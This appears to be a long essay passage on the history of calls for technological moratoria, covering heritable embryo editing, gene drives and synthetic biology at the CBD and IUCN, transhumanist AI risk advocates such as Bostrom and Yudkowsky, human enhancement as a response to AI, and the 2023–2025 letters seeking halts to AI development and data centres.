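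In July 2025, a team in Newcastle reported the first eight British births from mitochondrial donation. A clause passed by Congress blocks the procedure in the United States. Darnovsky was right that Britain had moved the limit on altering embryos, but ten years after Parliament's vote the country still prohibited editing the nuclear DNA of an embryo meant for pregnancy.

### He Jiankui and the 2019 call

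In November 2018 He Jiankui, a scientist in Shenzhen, announced the birth of twin girls from embryos he had edited. A third child followed. He Jiankui had tried to disable the gene for a protein that HIV commonly uses to enter cells. The fathers had the virus, but clinics could already prevent transmission by washing the sperm, so the children had little to gain. His own data suggested that the edits varied between cells and did not match the natural mutation that protects some people from HIV.

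Chinese guidelines had forbidden the procedure since 2003 but carried no criminal penalty. A court convicted He Jiankui of practising medicine illegally, and China later made implanting an edited embryo a specific crime. He served three years in prison and then returned to gene-editing research without the Chinese government's support, according to *The Likely Future of Heritable Human Genome Editing* (Foong, 2025), a summary of a talk by the Stanford law professor Hank Greely.

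In March 2019, Eric Lander, Françoise Baylis and 16 others, including Emmanuelle Charpentier and Feng Zhang, two leading developers of CRISPR, published *Adopt a moratorium on heritable genome editing* in *Nature*. It proposed that governments voluntarily promise not to allow any pregnancy with edited embryos, sperm or eggs for a fixed period, perhaps five years. Laboratory research could continue, as could treatments whose genetic changes patients do not pass on to their children.

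After that period a country could approve a particular use if it first announced its intention, perhaps two years ahead, and discussed the plan with other countries. It would then have to judge openly whether the use was justified and establish that its society broadly agreed. These terms were much clearer than the Center for Genetics and Society's terms for research cloning or ETC Group's for nanotechnology. The last condition is the hardest to apply because the article does not say how a government would measure broad agreement.

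BioEdge's *Scientists split over value of moratorium on editing the human germline* reported that Francis Collins, head of the US National Institutes of Health, strongly supported the call, but other scientists did not. David Baltimore, who had opposed Rifkin's proposed ban in 1983, thought a moratorium too rigid for a science that was changing quickly. The disagreement was narrower than in 1983, since Baltimore also considered He Jiankui's experiment irresponsible.

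No group of governments adopted the framework. In July 2019 the head of the World Health Organization said that regulators should not allow further work of this kind until people had properly considered its implications. The same month, senators Dianne Feinstein and Marco Rubio, who disagreed strongly about abortion, introduced a resolution calling for international ethical standards.

Darnovsky, of the Center for Genetics and Society, helped to write the *Geneva Statement on Heritable Human Genome Editing* (2020), which objected that scientists were still treating heritable editing mainly as a matter of safety. It argued that such editing is not a treatment for anyone, because the patient does not exist yet, and that the public should decide whether to pursue it before experts worked out how. Darnovsky and Baylis also helped to survey national policies that year. Of the 96 countries where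 they found a relevant policy, 75 prohibited using an edited embryo to start a pregnancy, five of them with possible exceptions, and none explicitly permitted it.

*Dignitas Personae*, a Vatican instruction of 2008, rejected germline therapy "in the present state of research" because the risks to the child were considerable and not yet controllable. It condemned enhancement for other reasons. The Vatican also objected to producing embryos in the laboratory at all, so safer editing alone would not have satisfied it.

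### Ten more years, and the companies

Gene therapy organisations renewed the demand in May 2025. Alliance for Regenerative Medicine's *Leading Gene and Cell Therapy Organizations Call for a 10-year Moratorium* (2025) traces it to a March conference in Washington, where religious leaders joined scientists and bioethicists. The alliance, once chaired by Lanphier, issued the call with two scientific societies. ISCT (2025), one of the two, cited the lack of evidence that editing is safe, the small number of cases where anyone would need it, and the lack of a worldwide ethical consensus. The call had no legal force, and BioNews' *International call for moratorium on genome editing of the human germline* describes it as guidance for national legislatures.

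The odds of inheritance support the argument that embryo editing is rarely needed. When two healthy parents both carry one faulty copy of the cystic fibrosis gene, each embryo has a one in four chance of inheriting the disease. If a clinic tests six embryos, the chance that all are affected is (1/4)⁶, or about one in 4,000. Selecting an unaffected embryo therefore works for nearly all such couples who can produce several. Editing would help mainly in the rare cases where every embryo is affected, for instance when both parents have the disease.

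In late 2025 Lucas Harrington, a CRISPR scientist, announced a company called Preventive with about $30 million to study whether embryo editing could safely prevent disease. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that Preventive's backers included Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and Brian Armstrong, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, and that the company had considered working in the United Arab Emirates. Harrington said that Preventive would not proceed to a pregnancy unless research showed the method was safe. Another start-up, the Manhattan Project, was revisiting He Jiankui's research, according to Truthdig's *Conservationists Endorse the Age of Synthetic Biology*.

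The societies repeated their call that November. ISCT's *Global Scientific Consortium Reaffirms Position on Human Heritable Genome Editing* (2025) objected to "commercial efforts to normalize" the practice and to the claim that the technology was ready. Evidence the next year still supported their position. ISCT (2026) drew attention to a June report that base editing, which changes single letters of DNA without cutting both strands, had repaired some mutations in human embryos and created others.

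Safety is a powerful argument while results like these keep coming, because people who disagree about God, abortion and inequality can all accept it. It explains the laws less well, since the Oviedo ban and Congress's clause both came before He Jiankui's experiment and would both remain in force even if editing became accurate. The safety argument influenced scientists most, by giving them a specific reason to refuse something that had made them generally uneasy.

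The safety argument also puts the campaigners in an uncomfortable position, since Preventive could say it was doing exactly the research that the argument calls for. Smith and Hunt (2026) seem to have noticed this difficulty in *Society is not ready to bet on embryo editing*. They listed lack of medical need before unproven safety, and asked for a moratorium until robust ethical and legal frameworks were also in place. A summit in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in May 2025 had moved further from the safety argument by calling for an international charter on emerging technologies and human dignity, according to Spiked Media's *Global Observatory for Genome Editing 2025* (2025).

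### How the biodiversity convention decides

Environmental groups took their demands mostly to the Convention on Biological Diversity, a 1992 treaty with 196 members. The United States signed it but never ratified it. The members meet about every two years and decide matters of substance by consensus, because they have never agreed on a rule for voting on them. At the October 2026 meeting in Yerevan, the Armenian president of the talks offered compromises on the hardest points and declared them adopted when nobody objected, according to Heinrich-Böll-Stiftung's *CBD-COP17* (2026). Decisions also require a quorum. The previous meeting, in Colombia, ran so late that it lost its quorum and had to resume months later in Rome, according to Carbon Brief's *COP17* (2026).

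Under this procedure a few determined governments can weaken any text, so decisions use mild verbs such as "invite", "urge" and "recommend". These decisions carry political weight, and officials cite them when writing national rules, but a government that ignores one faces no penalty. Campaigners often call such a decision a "de facto moratorium", meaning it stops a technology in practice without legally banning it. Whether that description is fair depends on the decision's wording and on what happened afterwards.

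The decision on sterile seeds has the best claim to being a moratorium, although it was not called one, because it specified both what should stop and what would allow it to resume. Meeting in Nairobi in May 2000, the members of the Convention on Biological Diversity recommended that governments not approve such seeds for field tests until scientific data could justify the tests. They also recommended that commercial use wait for open and strictly controlled assessments of the effects on nature, health, food security and farmers' livelihoods. In 2006, the members reaffirmed the decision after some governments had tried to allow case-by-case approval.

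Nobody has sold Terminator seeds, but the decision may not be the reason. Monsanto, the company with most to gain, had publicly promised not to commercialise them in October 1999, seven months earlier. India and Brazil then banned the technology by law. The decision probably did more to prevent the technology's return than to stop it initially.

### Gene drives

An animal normally passes each of its two copies of a gene to about half its offspring. But when an animal inherits one copy with a gene drive and one without, the drive cuts the ordinary copy, and the cell repairs the cut by copying the drive into it. Nearly all the animal's offspring then inherit the drive.

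The drive's spread through a population is easy to calculate in an ideal case, where the copying never fails, animals mate at random and the drive does them no harm. Let *q* be the share of ordinary copies. An animal can pass on an ordinary copy only if it inherited two of them, which happens with probability *q*², so each generation squares *q*. If the drive starts at 1 per cent, *q* starts at 0.99 and after *n* generations is 0.99 raised to the power 2ⁿ.

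| Generation | Share of gene copies with the drive | Share for an ordinary new gene with no advantage |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 1% | about 1% |
| 5 | 28% | about 1% |
| 7 | 72% | about 1% |
| 9 | 99% | about 1% |

Mosquitoes can pass through nine generations in less than a year. Real gene drives spread less effectively than an ideal one would, mainly because some cuts heal in a way that makes the gene resistant to further cutting. But in September 2018 a team at Imperial College London reported that a drive that made females sterile had wiped out caged populations of a malaria mosquito within 11 generations. Because such a drive spreads as mosquitoes breed, it is much closer to the self-replicating technology Joy had feared than sunscreen containing nanoparticles was.

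More than 160 groups had asked for a moratorium by the time the convention's members met in Cancún in December 2016. The members said only that their earlier advice to take a precautionary approach could also apply to some organisms with gene drives. Decision 14/19, adopted in Egypt two years later, calls on governments to consider releasing such organisms, even for experiments, only after a sound risk assessment of each case and with measures in place to limit harm. Where appropriate, governments should also seek or obtain the consent of Indigenous peoples and local communities who might be affected.

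After the parties to the Convention on Biological Diversity adopted a decision on gene drives in 2018, ETC Group announced that the United Nations had "hit the brakes". Researchers developing gene drives against malaria were also content, because the decision sets out how a release could go ahead. The researchers read the text more accurately. In 2000 the parties had told governments not to approve sterile seeds until certain conditions were met, whereas in 2018 they told governments how to consider approving gene drives. Several African governments had opposed a moratorium on gene drives. Malaria kills about 600,000 people a year, most of them young African children, and no comparable group stood to gain from sterile seeds.

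The convention has since moved further towards assessing risks. In 2024 its members approved guidance on gene drives that watchdog groups quoted by Truthdig called "hollowed out". At Yerevan they adopted decisions on synthetic biology, a broad term for newer kinds of genetic engineering, and on assessing the risks of modified organisms. The CBD Secretariat's *UN Biodiversity Conference charts Yerevan Pathway to accelerate global action for nature* (2026) reports both and does not mention a moratorium.

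### One vote in Abu Dhabi

The campaigners had also turned to the International Union for Conservation of Nature (IUCN), whose 1,500 or so members include governments, charities and Indigenous organisations. In 2004 its members called for a moratorium on further releases of genetically modified organisms. Government members, who had three votes each, approved it by 84 votes to 48, and non-governmental groups by 219 to 22, according to GMWatch's *The full spec on World Conservation Union's call for a GM moratorium* (2004). The world's area of genetically modified crops still more than doubled over the next 15 years.

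In October 2025 the members met in Abu Dhabi to consider two motions. Motion 87 set out a policy under which conservationists would judge each use of synthetic biology separately. POLLINIS, a French group that defends bees and other pollinators, proposed Motion 133, which asked for a moratorium on engineering wild species. Its co-sponsors included Nature Canada and an alliance of Amazonian Indigenous organisations. Third World Network carried an announcement that more than 90 groups supported the moratorium.

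The sponsors argued in IUCN's *Moratorium on genetically engineering wild species in natural ecosystems* (2025) that case-by-case assessment does not work in the wild, because nobody can recall an organism that spreads by itself and tests on one organism cannot predict its effects on a whole ecosystem. They also asked who had the authority to decide that a population should disappear.

Under the text that reached the final debate, members would have refrained from considering the release of modified wild organisms able to reproduce and spread in nature (IUCN). Research in closed laboratories would have continued, and the halt would have lasted until the congress voted to end it. The text included no criteria for deciding when to do so.

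The sponsors' argument is strong for gene drives but weaker for some other organisms the motion covered. A chestnut tree engineered to survive blight, for example, spreads slowly, and foresters can cut it down. The opponents' main argument was that extinction is irreversible too. More than 100 scientists signed a letter asking the union to keep gene editing available for endangered species, and more than 100 scientists and other experts signed another supporting the moratorium.

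Members voted on the policy before the moratorium. Germany wanted to postpone the policy vote until members could read the moratorium text, but lost a procedural vote, as Nyingi, Bertram and colleagues (2025) recorded on 14 October in *IUCN World Conservation Congress Highlights*. The policy then passed with 88 per cent support, according to *Innovation Wins* (2025), a statement from Revive & Restore, an American group that funds such research. Some members may have seen less need for a moratorium after agreeing to judge each case separately.

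The next day Minderoo, an Australian foundation that opposed the moratorium, argued that it was out of order because it contradicted Decision 14/19, which campaigners had welcomed as a restraint. Members did not settle that question. They accepted five amendments to the moratorium, then narrowly rejected the amended motion, according to IISD's *Summary report, 9–15 October 2025* (2025). IUCN's *8th Sitting vote results* (2025) lists it as not approved. GMWatch's *IUCN votes on gene editing in conservation* (2025), an account by campaigners for the moratorium, reports that it lost by one vote, and Truthdig gives the same figure.

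IUCN said its new policy neither supported nor opposed synthetic biology, but hardly anyone else took it that way. Susan Lieberman of the Wildlife Conservation Society (WCS), which had opposed the moratorium, called the policy "a victory for science, for ethics" in WCS's *IUCN Members Choose Science and Ethics in Landmark Vote on Synthetic Biology*. Beyond GM, the British group whose report GMWatch published, called the outcome a betrayal of conservation's first principles. It counted 17 British members that had voted for the policy, including the Royal Society for the Protection of Birds and WWF's British branch, and urged readers to stop donating to groups that would not take a precautionary position. Friends of the Earth still opposed releases, but much of the conservation movement no longer sided with the campaigners for restraint. The congress meets every four years, so members' next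 regular chance to reconsider the policy is in 2029.

### Why some limits held

The limits on embryo editing have held better, with one known breach that produced three children. They forbid a single act, starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo, which requires a clinic and a doctor who could lose their licence. Most couples who might want editing can choose among their embryos instead, so few people have had a strong reason to fight the limits. The breach happened where violating them carried no criminal penalty. If there is another, it will probably involve a company willing to travel to a country with weak rules.

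National governments have imposed restrictions on modifying wild species that international bodies could not. Grist reported that a non-profit group released 16,000 genetically modified mosquitoes in Burkina Faso in August 2025 as part of a malaria project, and that the authorities shut the project down a week later. The mosquitoes did not carry a gene drive. Peru has passed a law extending its moratorium on modified organisms meant for release, and Mexico has banned the growing of genetically modified maize. Nobody had released a gene drive into the wild by the time of the Abu Dhabi vote, but the developers were not ready to, so the convention's advice had not really been tested.

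Neither campaign drew much on Joy. The embryo campaigners relied on older arguments about safety, equality and dignity. Opponents of gene drives feared uncontrolled spread, as Joy had, but they could draw on ETC Group's idea of "green goo" and on long experience with invasive species. The moratorium motion mentions generative AI only as a tool that engineers were starting to use to design microbes and viruses.

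Scientists outside both campaigns came closest to relinquishment. Many biological molecules can exist in left-handed and right-handed forms, but living things use only one form of each. A bacterium built from the opposite forms might escape the immune systems and predators that keep ordinary bacteria in check. In December 2024, 38 scientists, some of whom had worked towards such mirror life, wrote in *Science* that nobody should try to create it and that funders should not support the attempt. The immunologist Ruslan Medzhitov, quoted by Truthdig, said that "the only safe mirror bacterium is one that doesn't exist." The 38 scientists did what Joy had asked of scientists, and for the same reason, but only for one organism, which nobody yet knew how to make.

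## The first AI risk advocates and their quarrel with bioconservatives

Several of the first people to organise against the dangers of advanced AI were transhumanists. They agreed with Joy that new technology might end in human extinction, but they also hoped it would make people healthier, cleverer and longer-lived. They saw Fukuyama, Kass and McKibben as opponents. In the early 2000s some of these transhumanists wanted faster progress towards superintelligence, AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly every intellectual task.

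### Bostrom's case against bans

Nick Bostrom, who later answered bioconservatives' arguments about dignity and devised the reversal test, founded the World Transhumanist Association with the philosopher David Pearce in early 1998. Bostrom wrote in *A History of Transhumanist Thought* that they wanted an academically respectable home for transhumanists of all political views. By the mid-2000s the association had about 3,000 members in more than 100 countries.

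In spring 2001 Bostrom gave a paper on human extinction at a gathering of Drexler's Foresight Institute. Bostrom (2001) announced the paper by e-mail and said he would present it again at Transvision, a transhumanist conference in Berlin. The published version, *Existential Risks* (Bostrom 2002), defined an existential risk as one that threatens either to destroy intelligent life that originated on Earth or to reduce its potential permanently and drastically.

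The second half of that definition set Bostrom against the bioconservatives. He also counted it as an existential disaster if people survived but never reached a "posthuman" stage. He wrote that this could happen if a "fundamentalist religious or ecological movement" came to dominate the world and permanently stopped technological progress. He thought outcomes of this kind were much less likely than sudden extinction, but a world that permanently settled for McKibben's "enough" would still have been a catastrophe by his definition.

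Bostrom ranked possible causes of sudden extinction roughly by probability and put a badly programmed superintelligence fourth. In his example, someone asks the machine to solve a mathematical problem, and it turns all the matter in the solar system into a giant calculator, killing the person who asked. He thought it would be misguided to put the total chance of existential disaster below 25 per cent.

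He nevertheless doubted that bans would work. He thought that probably nobody could prevent the development of a technology with large commercial potential, and that a single breach of a ban on self-copying nanomachines might be fatal. He instead proposed "differential technological development", which meant slowing dangerous technologies and hastening protective ones so that the defences came first. He also wanted superintelligence early, reasoning that people would have to face its dangers eventually and that, once they had it, it could help them with the other dangers.

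To illustrate the argument with invented figures, suppose that superintelligence and nanotechnology each carry a 20 per cent risk of catastrophe, but that a safe superintelligence would cut the risk from nanotechnology to 5 per cent. If nanotechnology comes first, the chance of surviving both is 0.8 × 0.8, or 64 per cent. If superintelligence comes first, it is 0.8 × 0.95, or 76 per cent. This assumes that superintelligence is equally dangerous whenever it arrives. If extra years of research would cut its risk to 2 per cent, waiting gives a chance of 0.8 × 0.98, or 78 per cent, and hurrying no longer has an advantage. The later case for halting AI depends on the possibility that more research time would reduce the risk in this way.

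Bostrom accepted some restraint. If a laboratory built an assembler before anyone had a defence against dangerous copies, he wanted temporary limits on its use and thorough monitoring. He supported using force, as a last resort, against a country that refused to join. ETC Group had asked for a halt to the same technology without proposing force. Bostrom thanked Joy for discussions that helped with his paper, so Joy was in closer contact with him than with most of the restraint campaigners.

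He had less sympathy for the precautionary principle. He accepted that people must act on their best estimate of a risk, but thought that versions about the burden of proof, such as the Wingspread statement, could easily become too simple. He also rejected maximin, which compares options only by their worst outcomes. Because every option could end in extinction, people following maximin would choose whatever they would enjoy most if the end were near. He preferred to maximise the chance of avoiding existential disaster.

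### The Singularity Institute

Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence with Brian and Sabine Atkins in July 2000, three months after Joy's essay appeared. The institute, renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013, describes its original goal as accelerating progress towards AI smarter than people. According to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, it gave its purpose on tax forms as "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". Its founders therefore hoped to build the kind of machine that Joy had argued should not be built.

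According to MIRI, Yudkowsky realised between 2000 and 2003 that making a superintelligent machine share human values would be a problem, now called the alignment problem. He thought that simple rules, such as the novelist Isaac Asimov's three laws of robotics, would have deadly unintended consequences. He wanted the AI to work out what people would choose if they were better informed and better able to reflect. The institute turned most of its research to this problem, but it still wanted someone to build superintelligence eventually.

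The Singularity Institute's early audience overlapped with Bostrom's. Yudkowsky was a senior associate of the Foresight Institute, which carried his announcement *Singularity Institute receives tax-exempt status*. Some people in that circle respected the environmental campaigners. In 2003 a subscriber forwarded a *New York Times* article about ETC Group, *From Nanotechnology's Sidelines, One More Warning* (Feder, 2003), to a transhumanist mailing list. The article quoted Foresight's president, Christine Peterson, who called Pat Mooney a "sincere, smart man" and said that making fun of him was the wrong approach. Peterson had questioned Mooney's demand for a moratorium, and he had replied, "It gets people's attention."

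The institute's best-known early supporter was Peter Thiel, the co-founder of PayPal and a self-described libertarian. Reason's *'Technology Is at the Center'* describes a party at Thiel's house in San Francisco to launch the institute's second Singularity Summit. Thiel was then one of the institute's advisers. In a conversation published by Open Philanthropy (2011), an interviewer observed that many impressive people spoke at the institute's events but few explicitly endorsed its mission. The institute replied that its two biggest endorsers were probably Thiel and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype.

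Thiel wanted faster technological progress, but Hagey (2025) traces how his support unintentionally helped spread apocalyptic ideas about AI among the people building it. By early 2023, Thiel was publicly complaining that Yudkowsky's circle had gone from transhumanism to something like Luddism.

### The exchange of 2004

In autumn 2004 the magazine *Foreign Policy* asked eight writers which idea would most threaten humanity's welfare if people embraced it. Fukuyama (2004) chose transhumanism. In *Transhumanism*, he admitted that it was tempting to dismiss the movement as a cult, but he thought its aims were implicit in much ordinary medical research. He expected each small step to look reasonable, so that people would "nibble at biotechnology's tempting offerings" without noticing the moral harm.

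Fukuyama repeated his argument that equal rights depend on a shared human essence, and added that human traits are so connected that changing one would change the others in ways nobody could predict. People who were never aggressive could not defend themselves, he wrote, and people who never felt jealousy would never feel love. He ended with an appeal to the greens, whose movement had taught people humility towards the rest of nature. He thought people needed a similar humility about human nature.

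Bostrom (2004), in *Transhumanism*, rejected Fukuyama's argument about equality, saying it needed three assumptions: that a human essence exists, that only beings who have it deserve equal rights, and that enhancement would destroy it. Bostrom doubted the first but concentrated on the other two. He wrote that nobody would deny a conscious, morally responsible visitor from space moral standing just because she was not human. Fukuyama could avoid this difficulty by defining the essence broadly, as the capacity for moral agency, but Bostrom argued that a better memory or a longer life would not take that capacity away.

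This is a strong reply about rights, but Bostrom did not answer the point about linked traits. He agreed that discrimination and unequal access were real dangers, and wanted enhancements to be as widely available and affordable as possible. He concluded that the only real danger from transhumanism was that people might find it more attractive than "reactionary bioconservatism".

Neither man mentioned AI, although the magazine had asked about threats to humanity and Bostrom had published a list of them two years earlier. Bostrom came a little closer to his opponents in his history of transhumanism. George Annas and his colleagues wanted to make heritable changes to human beings a crime against humanity. Bostrom rejected that, but wrote that the term could apply to building a superintelligent machine without a thorough risk analysis and adequate safety features, if the machine could destroy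 the human race.

### Hughes's map

James Hughes, a sociologist who ran the World Transhumanist Association, tried to explain why the quarrel did not follow the usual party lines. In *Citizen Cyborg* (2004), he opposed Kass and Fukuyama, but also the enthusiasts who wanted no limits on enhancement. He argued for "democratic transhumanism", in which governments would make the technologies safe and available to everyone.

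In *TechnoProgressive Biopolitics and Human Enhancement*, Hughes (2009) explained that twentieth-century parties differed on economics and culture. He added biopolitics as a third axis, with transhumanists at one end and bioconservatives at the other. Two positions on each axis make eight combinations, but he thought four groups mattered most in the United States. The table places some of the people in the enhancement dispute in these four groups.

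| | Left | Right or libertarian |
|---|---|---|
| **For enhancement** | James Hughes | Max More and the early Extropians; Peter Thiel; Ronald Bailey |
| **Against enhancement** | Jeremy Rifkin, Bill McKibben, Judy Norsigian, Brent Blackwelder, Richard Hayes, Pat Mooney | Leon Kass, Francis Fukuyama, Wesley J. Smith |

Most of the lower row follows a 2005 lecture in which Hughes (2006) described bioconservatism as an increasingly self-conscious coalition. *In defense of posthuman dignity* (Bostrom, 2005) also lists Rifkin and McKibben as bioconservatives, alongside Kass and Fukuyama. Bostrom and Yudkowsky belong in the upper row, but their writings on enhancement and extinction don't place them clearly on the left or the right.

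The map accounts well for the alliance against cloning, whose members disagreed about abortion and the economy but were close on the third axis. *Reason* accepted this axis in *Trans-Human Expressway* but thought Hughes trusted democracy too much, since the social democracies he admired, such as Germany and France, had already outlawed many of the technologies he wanted them to provide. The Center for Bioethics and Culture's *Book Review Citizen Cyborg by James Hughes* (2005) called transhumanism a "materialist quasi-religion" and Hughes its evangelist.

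Dale Carrico, who shared much of Hughes's politics, made a better criticism of the map. In IEET's *The Trouble with "Transhumanism"*, he objected that describing the debate as a contest between transhumanists and Luddites makes each side look more united than it is, since many people who oppose one technology welcome others. McKibben, for example, accepted gene therapy and some embryo screening.

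The third axis also concerns what people may do to their bodies and their children, so it leaves out the danger of losing control of a machine. In the same lecture, Hughes rejected "an attitude of relinquishment" and asked how humans, posthumans and AIs could live together without a civil war. He treated intelligent machines mainly as possible citizens, because he thought any intelligent person, human or not, should have rights. Joy is hard to place on such a map, and Yudkowsky could later demand a halt to AI while staying at the transhumanist end.

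### From building AI to stopping it

MIRI's leaders began to worry in 2017 that AI smarter than people might arrive fairly soon, and by 2020 they doubted that their research would solve alignment in time. In March 2023, Yudkowsky called in *Time* for an indefinite worldwide halt to large AI training runs. He wanted governments to be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by air strike, a proposal that resembles the last resort Bostrom had described for nanotechnology in 2002. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, made a longer case for a halt in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025).

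MIRI now wants all AI development to stop until someone has solved alignment. This moratorium would cover development itself, so it is closer to Joy's relinquishment than Fukuyama's proposed regulator was. But unlike McKibben, MIRI's leaders would accept a superintelligence if people knew how to make it safe.

Others developed similar fears independently of transhumanism. The philosopher John Leslie published a book on human extinction in 1996, two years before the World Transhumanist Association was founded, and Bostrom drew on it. The astronomer Martin Rees and the American judge Richard Posner followed with their own books in 2003 and 2004. Later, the computer scientists Stuart Russell, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio came to the subject through their work on AI. Some of the first organisers and donors therefore had a transhumanist background, but the argument that AI could escape control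 does not depend on it.

### Smarter people as an answer to AI

Some of those first organisers still want to enhance human beings, and now give AI as a reason. In *Why would making humans smarter help?*, an online supplement to their book, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that alignment is probably solvable but too hard for people as they are. They compare today's researchers to alchemists, who could not tell a feeling of insight from real knowledge of how to make gold. A mistake about superintelligence, unlike an alchemist's, might kill everyone.

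AI companies hope that AI itself will do the research. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that any AI able to solve the problem would already be dangerous, and that nobody could check its answer. People one or two steps beyond Albert Einstein or the mathematician John von Neumann might notice their own errors before acting on them. They would also have ordinary human brains and emotions, so others would have better reason to trust them than an AI. Yudkowsky and Soares call the plan "very uncertain" and also want governments to explore other approaches.

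According to Mother Jones (2026), the mathematician Tsvi Benson-Tilsen spent seven years at MIRI and concluded that he was not clever enough to solve alignment. In late 2024 he founded the Berkeley Genomics Project, which is unaffiliated with the university, to build a case for editing human embryos. Its Manifund funding appeal, *Accelerating strong human germline genomic engineering to make lots of geniuses*, gives reducing existential risk as the ultimate goal. According to the appeal, the only hope is to delay AI until people can align it.

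Choosing among embryos would not produce the geniuses the plan requires. *Mother Jones* cites a 2019 calculation that picking the best of five embryos would add about 2.5 IQ points. If predicted scores follow a bell curve, the best of five is on average 1.16 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 1,000 is 3.24. A couple with 1,000 embryos and the same genetic test could therefore expect to gain about 7 points (2.5 × 3.24 ÷ 1.16). Better tests would help, but a mind beyond von Neumann's would probably require changing a very large number of genes, which nobody can yet do safely.

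Time is another obstacle, since a child born in 2031 would not turn 25 until 2056. Benson-Tilsen thinks there may be time, because he puts the chance that AI turns against humanity by 2050 at about 20 per cent. But *FAQ Isn't AGI coming too soon for reprogenetics to help* acknowledges that it is "very common" to object that AI will arrive first, within a decade or two. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that the plan cannot work during an AI race. They say governments must first shut down the AI companies, which would give enhanced researchers years or decades to work.

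In *HIA and X-risk part 1* (2025), Benson-Tilsen wrote that several people had raised the concern that people made smarter by human intelligence amplification (HIA) would build dangerous AI sooner. The objection is serious because intelligence helps people who ignore a danger as much as those who want to prevent it. A lasting halt to AI development would largely answer it, so here too the case for enhancement depends on stopping AI first.

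Bioconservatives have further reasons to object. Kass and Sandel feared that parents would see a child as something they had designed. Here, other people would want the child to save the world, and the child might grow up feeling obliged to do it. Fukuyama argued that human traits are linked, an argument Bostrom left unanswered in 2004. If intelligence is tied to other parts of a person's character, a large increase might change the motives that were supposed to make enhanced people trustworthy and safer than machines. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that the increase should be modest and gradual, and that the researchers should be visibly altruistic beforehand. However, a modest increase is less likely to solve the problem.

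The left's older fear of a genetic caste system also applies. The funders of genetic start-ups include Thiel, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Vitalik Buterin, the founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum. Buterin has also given about $5.4 million to MIRI, according to its list of *Top Contributors*. When *Mother Jones* asked Benson-Tilsen what would stop billionaires from taking over the technology, he admitted he had no great answer. The magazine presents the enthusiasm for AI and for genetic enhancement as a single refusal to accept limits, much as McKibben might. That description fits Altman, who is building AI and investing in embryo editing, better than Yudkowsky, who wants OpenAI closed.

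Yudkowsky and Soares have invited opponents of enhancement to work with them. They wrote that people who disagree about enhancement can still "shake hands" on shutting down frontier AI development, and argue afterwards about whether the law should forbid enhancement or subsidise it. A bioconservative could accept this without giving anything up, as long as the existing bans on embryo editing stayed in force in the meantime. The Berkeley Genomics Project is already arguing for editing.

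## Calls to halt data centres and superintelligence after 2023

After 2023, environmental groups asked governments to halt the building of data centres, the warehouses of computers that train and run AI. AI risk advocates asked governments to halt the development of superintelligence. The lists of signers show that conservatives and greens joined forces with AI risk advocates to different extents.

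### The letters of 2023

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. OpenAI had released GPT-4 a week earlier. The institute's open letter warned of propaganda, mass automation and a loss of control over AI, and more than 30,000 people signed it. The halt would have applied only to training, so laboratories could have kept selling and studying their existing models. McKibben supported the letter publicly, but leaders at OpenAI, Microsoft and Google rejected it, according to O'Brien's *Experts* (2023).

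Two months later, executives from all three companies signed a different text. The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* is a single sentence, which says that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war but proposes no measures. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the center, told O'Brien that he had kept it short to include scientists who might disagree about the most likely dangers and the best remedies. Rifkin had also assembled broad coalitions around loosely worded texts, and some of his signers later regretted signing. Hendrycks's signers were less likely to, because the statement committed them to so little.

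McKibben signed the statement, listing his post at Middlebury College. He told O'Brien that the world had ignored early warnings about climate change, and that this time people should think carefully while they still had a choice. Fortune's *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.'s dangers* (2023) reports that he cited those warnings again when asked whether he might be drawing attention away from the climate.

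By May 2023 there was some overlap between the two sides. The restraint campaigner closest to Joy had signed a warning about extinction alongside Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. But his signature did not commit any organisation, and when American environmental groups took up AI in large numbers, they did so for other reasons.

### The data-centre letter

Guidance from the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, gives several examples of local halts on data centres and calls for them. In Ohio, a moratorium on connecting new data centres to one power company's grid ended in July 2025. The Citizens Action Coalition wanted a moratorium across Indiana on the largest AI data centres, and three Indigenous groups and coalitions asked for a three-year moratorium on tribal lands.

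On 8 December 2025, more than 230 organisations sent Congress a letter asking for a national moratorium on new data centres. Food & Water Watch, an American environmental group, organised the letter and published it as *National Data Center Moratorium Now!* (2025). More than 50 of the signers came from New York State, according to the group's *50+ New York Groups Call for Moratorium on New Data Centers* (2025). Many were small local groups that had fought gas pipelines, fracking or nuclear plants.

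The letter's arguments are mostly environmental and economic. It says that if the number of data centres tripled in five years, they would use as much electricity as about 30 million households and as much water, for cooling, as 18.5 million households. Fossil fuels supply 56 per cent of data centres' electricity. The letter also blames data centres for much of a 21.3 per cent rise in electricity prices between 2021 and 2024, which it says "drastically" outpaced inflation. This is one of its weaker claims, because consumer prices overall rose by about 16 per cent over the same years and expensive gas pushed up power bills in 2022.

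Jobs are the letter's main concern about AI itself. It cites an AI executive's forecast that the technology could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within five years. This is an odd source for critics of the industry to rely on, since executives have a reason to exaggerate what their products can do. The letter also mentions social instability and economic concentration. It does not mention people losing control of AI, and uses the word "runaway" to describe the damage the industry is doing to communities and the environment.

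The signers asked for a halt to the approval and construction of new data centres until "adequate regulations" could "fully protect" communities, families, the environment and health. Friends of the Earth had also used the word "adequate" in its 2006 demand about sunscreens, but it named the safety studies it wanted. The data-centre letter doesn't specify which regulations would be adequate. Because almost no law protects people fully, the moratorium might never end if the demand were read strictly. A sympathetic Congress would probably read it as a request for rules on power, water and electricity bills.

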